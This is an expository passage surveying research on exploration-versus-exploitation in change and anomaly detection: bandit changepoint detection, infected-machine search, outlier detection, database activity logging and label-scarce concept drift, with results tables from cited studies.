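A detector that can watch several streams and always chooses those with the highest sums can get stuck on the same ones. One fix is to add a small constant to the sum of every unwatched stream at each step, which works like the bonus in the upper confidence bound method. Nobody has a formula for the best constant, but Halme and Koivunen report that small positive values work better in practice than zero.

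*Bandit Quickest Changepoint Detection* (Gopalan, Lakshminarayanan and Saligrama, 2021) examines how quickly a detector can find a change when it must choose what to observe. For example, a steerable sensor monitoring many locations can either focus on one or cover a wide area with a weaker signal from each. The paper proves that the detection delay cannot be much shorter than log(1/α)/I, where α is the allowed false-alarm probability and I is the information from the most informative action.

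In this model, focusing on the one location out of 100 that has changed gives 100 times as much information as a wide view of all of them. For a change of one standard deviation and a false-alarm probability of 1 in 1,000, the formula gives a detection time of about 14 readings when the sensor is focused on that location and 1,400 with the wide view. Focusing on random locations would also take about 1,400, since only one reading in 100 would be of the right place. To approach the limit, a detector therefore has to learn which location to focus on.

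Their method is a version of epsilon-greedy:

1. With probability epsilon, it chooses a sensing action at random.
2. Otherwise, it uses the exploratory readings so far to estimate which change would best explain them, and takes the action that would give the most information about that change.
3. It raises a drift alarm when the evidence for a change passes a threshold.

In the limit of very rare false alarms, the delay is at most 8/(1 − epsilon) times the lower bound, or 10 times if epsilon is 0.2. This factor gets smaller as epsilon shrinks because, when false alarms are this rare, the detector needs so many readings to confirm a change that the time spent finding it hardly matters. At ordinary false-alarm rates, exploration matters more, because a detector with a tiny epsilon could spend a long time looking in the wrong place.

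#### Finding the source of an alarm

The search is easier when an anomaly is already known to exist. *Searching for Anomalies over Composite Hypotheses* (Hemo, Gafni and colleagues, 2019) studies the search that follows an alarm, for example when one computer on a network is infected and nobody knows which. The algorithm checks the computers in turn until exactly one looks abnormal, then checks only that one until the evidence is strong enough to declare it infected. If it starts to look normal, or a second computer starts to look abnormal, the algorithm goes back to checking them in turn.

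The expected time the algorithm spends exploring, by checking machines in turn, stays below a fixed limit however small an error probability the user demands. Most comparable search methods need exploration that grows with the logarithm of the required accuracy. Suppose there are 100 machines and infection shifts a machine's readings by one standard deviation. The algorithm needs about 18 readings from the infected machine for an error probability of at most 1%, and about 37 for one in a million, but the limit on exploration is the same in both cases.

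The algorithm can stop exploring because its mistakes correct themselves. If it mistakes a healthy machine for the infected one, further readings from that machine reveal the error. If the infected machine looks healthy, no machine looks abnormal, so the algorithm resumes its search. The two-option learner could not correct its mistake this way because it no longer tried the option it was wrong about.

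The result assumes that exactly one machine is infected, that the algorithm checks one machine at a time, and that normal and abnormal readings come from separate ranges of possible settings. In a version where the detector must also learn what normal looks like from the healthy machines, Hemo and colleagues schedule a logarithmically growing amount of exploration and prove only that the error shrinks towards zero. The algorithm cannot replace a change test because it assumes that an anomaly is present.

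A detector may also have to learn its threshold by sampling. In *Adaptive Double-Exploration Tradeoff for Outlier Detection*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) define an outlier as a process whose average lies a set number of standard deviations above the average of all the processes. A payment service could use this rule to find shops with unusually high fraud rates. The method estimates both the individual averages and the threshold that depends on them, and at each step it samples to improve whichever estimate is more uncertain.

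#### Which database users to log

Companies record what their staff do in databases so that they can detect theft and misuse, but they can't record everything. In *Diversifying Database Activity Monitoring with Bandits*, Grushka-Cohen, Biller and colleagues (2019) simulated 200 users over 3,000 periods, where the system could log 20 users at a time. At random moments, a user's behaviour changed for 200 to 300 periods, as if someone had taken over the account.

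One strategy always logged the 20 users whom a security officer thought riskiest at the start. The others spent part of the capacity on random users and the rest on those with the highest recent risk. Grushka-Cohen and colleagues use epsilon for the share spent on exploitation, the reverse of the usual meaning, so the table gives the exploration share instead:

| Capacity spent on random users | Risky activity logged, as a share of the maximum | Anomalies found, relative to logging everyone |
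|---|---|---|
| None (fixed list) | 51% | 8% |
| 20% | 86% | 67% |
| 50% | 70% | 78% |
| 80% | 48% | 83% |
| All | 26% | 88% |

These figures assume that the officer's initial knowledge was imperfect. Even with perfect initial knowledge, the fixed list captured 68% of the possible risk, less than the strategy with 20% exploration, because users' risk changed later.

The best share depends on what the company wants from its logs. Of the shares tested, 20% recorded the largest amount of risky activity. Logging people at random worked best for finding compromised accounts, although most of the capacity then went to harmless activity.

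The simulation probably overstates the benefit of random logging, because each anomaly lasted so long. A user whom the system logs 10% of the time appears in the records about 25 times during an anomaly of 250 periods, but a random check has only one chance to catch a theft that takes one payment. The comparison with a baseline that never changes also does not separate the benefit of exploring from that of updating, as in the card-fraud test of Soemers and colleagues.

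### A change in a small part of the data

A change that affects only a few inputs is hard to find when labels are scarce. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* tests a method for finding such changes on models that predict a number from several inputs. At each step the method can request 20 labels, which show the model's error at 20 chosen points. The exploration rate is the share of those labels that goes to regions the method has not visited for a long time. The rest go to points close to earlier ones where the model made large errors.

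In the two-input test described earlier, more exploration delayed detection. The method needed about 140 more labels to detect the change at an exploration rate of 0.8 than at 0.2, with false alarms averaging one every 200 steps at both rates.

The exploration rate should have little effect on how soon a label first lands in the changed region. Before the change, the model's largest errors are noise scattered over the whole range of inputs, so exploitation labels are scattered too. Whatever the rate, about one label in 100, or one every five steps, should land in the changed region. The rate mainly affects how many labels go back to that region after the first large error, with more going back when the rate is low. A method that exploited only a fixed set of points would not explore by accident in this way, and a low rate could hurt it badly.

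The table sets that test, in which the shift was three noise standard deviations, beside others that do not follow the pattern so neatly:

| Test | Rate 0.2 | Rate 0.5 | Rate 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, sudden shift of 3, in 1% of the range | 17.8 steps | 21.4 | 25.0 |
| Two inputs, sudden shift of 1, in 1% | 120 | 147 | 128 |
| Three inputs, sudden shift of 2.5, in 1% | 26.3 | 23.5 | 43.1 |
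| Two inputs, gradual shift of 3, in 1% | 34.4 | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| Three inputs, gradual shift of 3, in 3% | 25.2 | 23.5 | 29.3 |

With a shift of only one standard deviation, the middle rate had the longest delay. This difference may be chance, since each figure is an average of 100 runs with a standard error of 10 to 14 steps. All three delays are also not much shorter than the 200 steps between the method's false alarms.

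The middle rate was slightly faster than the lowest in several other cases, especially for gradual changes that affected 3% of the range. The study suggests that a method that explores too little can waste labels on temporary spikes when a change builds up slowly. Most of these differences are also small enough to be due to chance. The high rate was the slowest in nearly every test, and the study recommends rates between 0.2 and 0.5. No single rate was best throughout, which is also why the customs researchers built a system that adjusts its share of exploration over time.

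Averaged over the tests of sudden change, choosing labels this way at a rate of 0.5 cut detection time by 39% compared with choosing them at random. The study also tested the method on British electricity prices. It fitted a model to 2020, when prices were stable, and tried to detect the 2022 energy crisis using only 8 of the 48 half-hourly prices each day. The method raised drift alarms in March and August, much as a test using all 48 prices did, and its samples showed that the largest changes came at about 4 to 5 p.m. Random sampling detected only the August change. This was one market in one crisis, and a different random draw might have caught the March change too.
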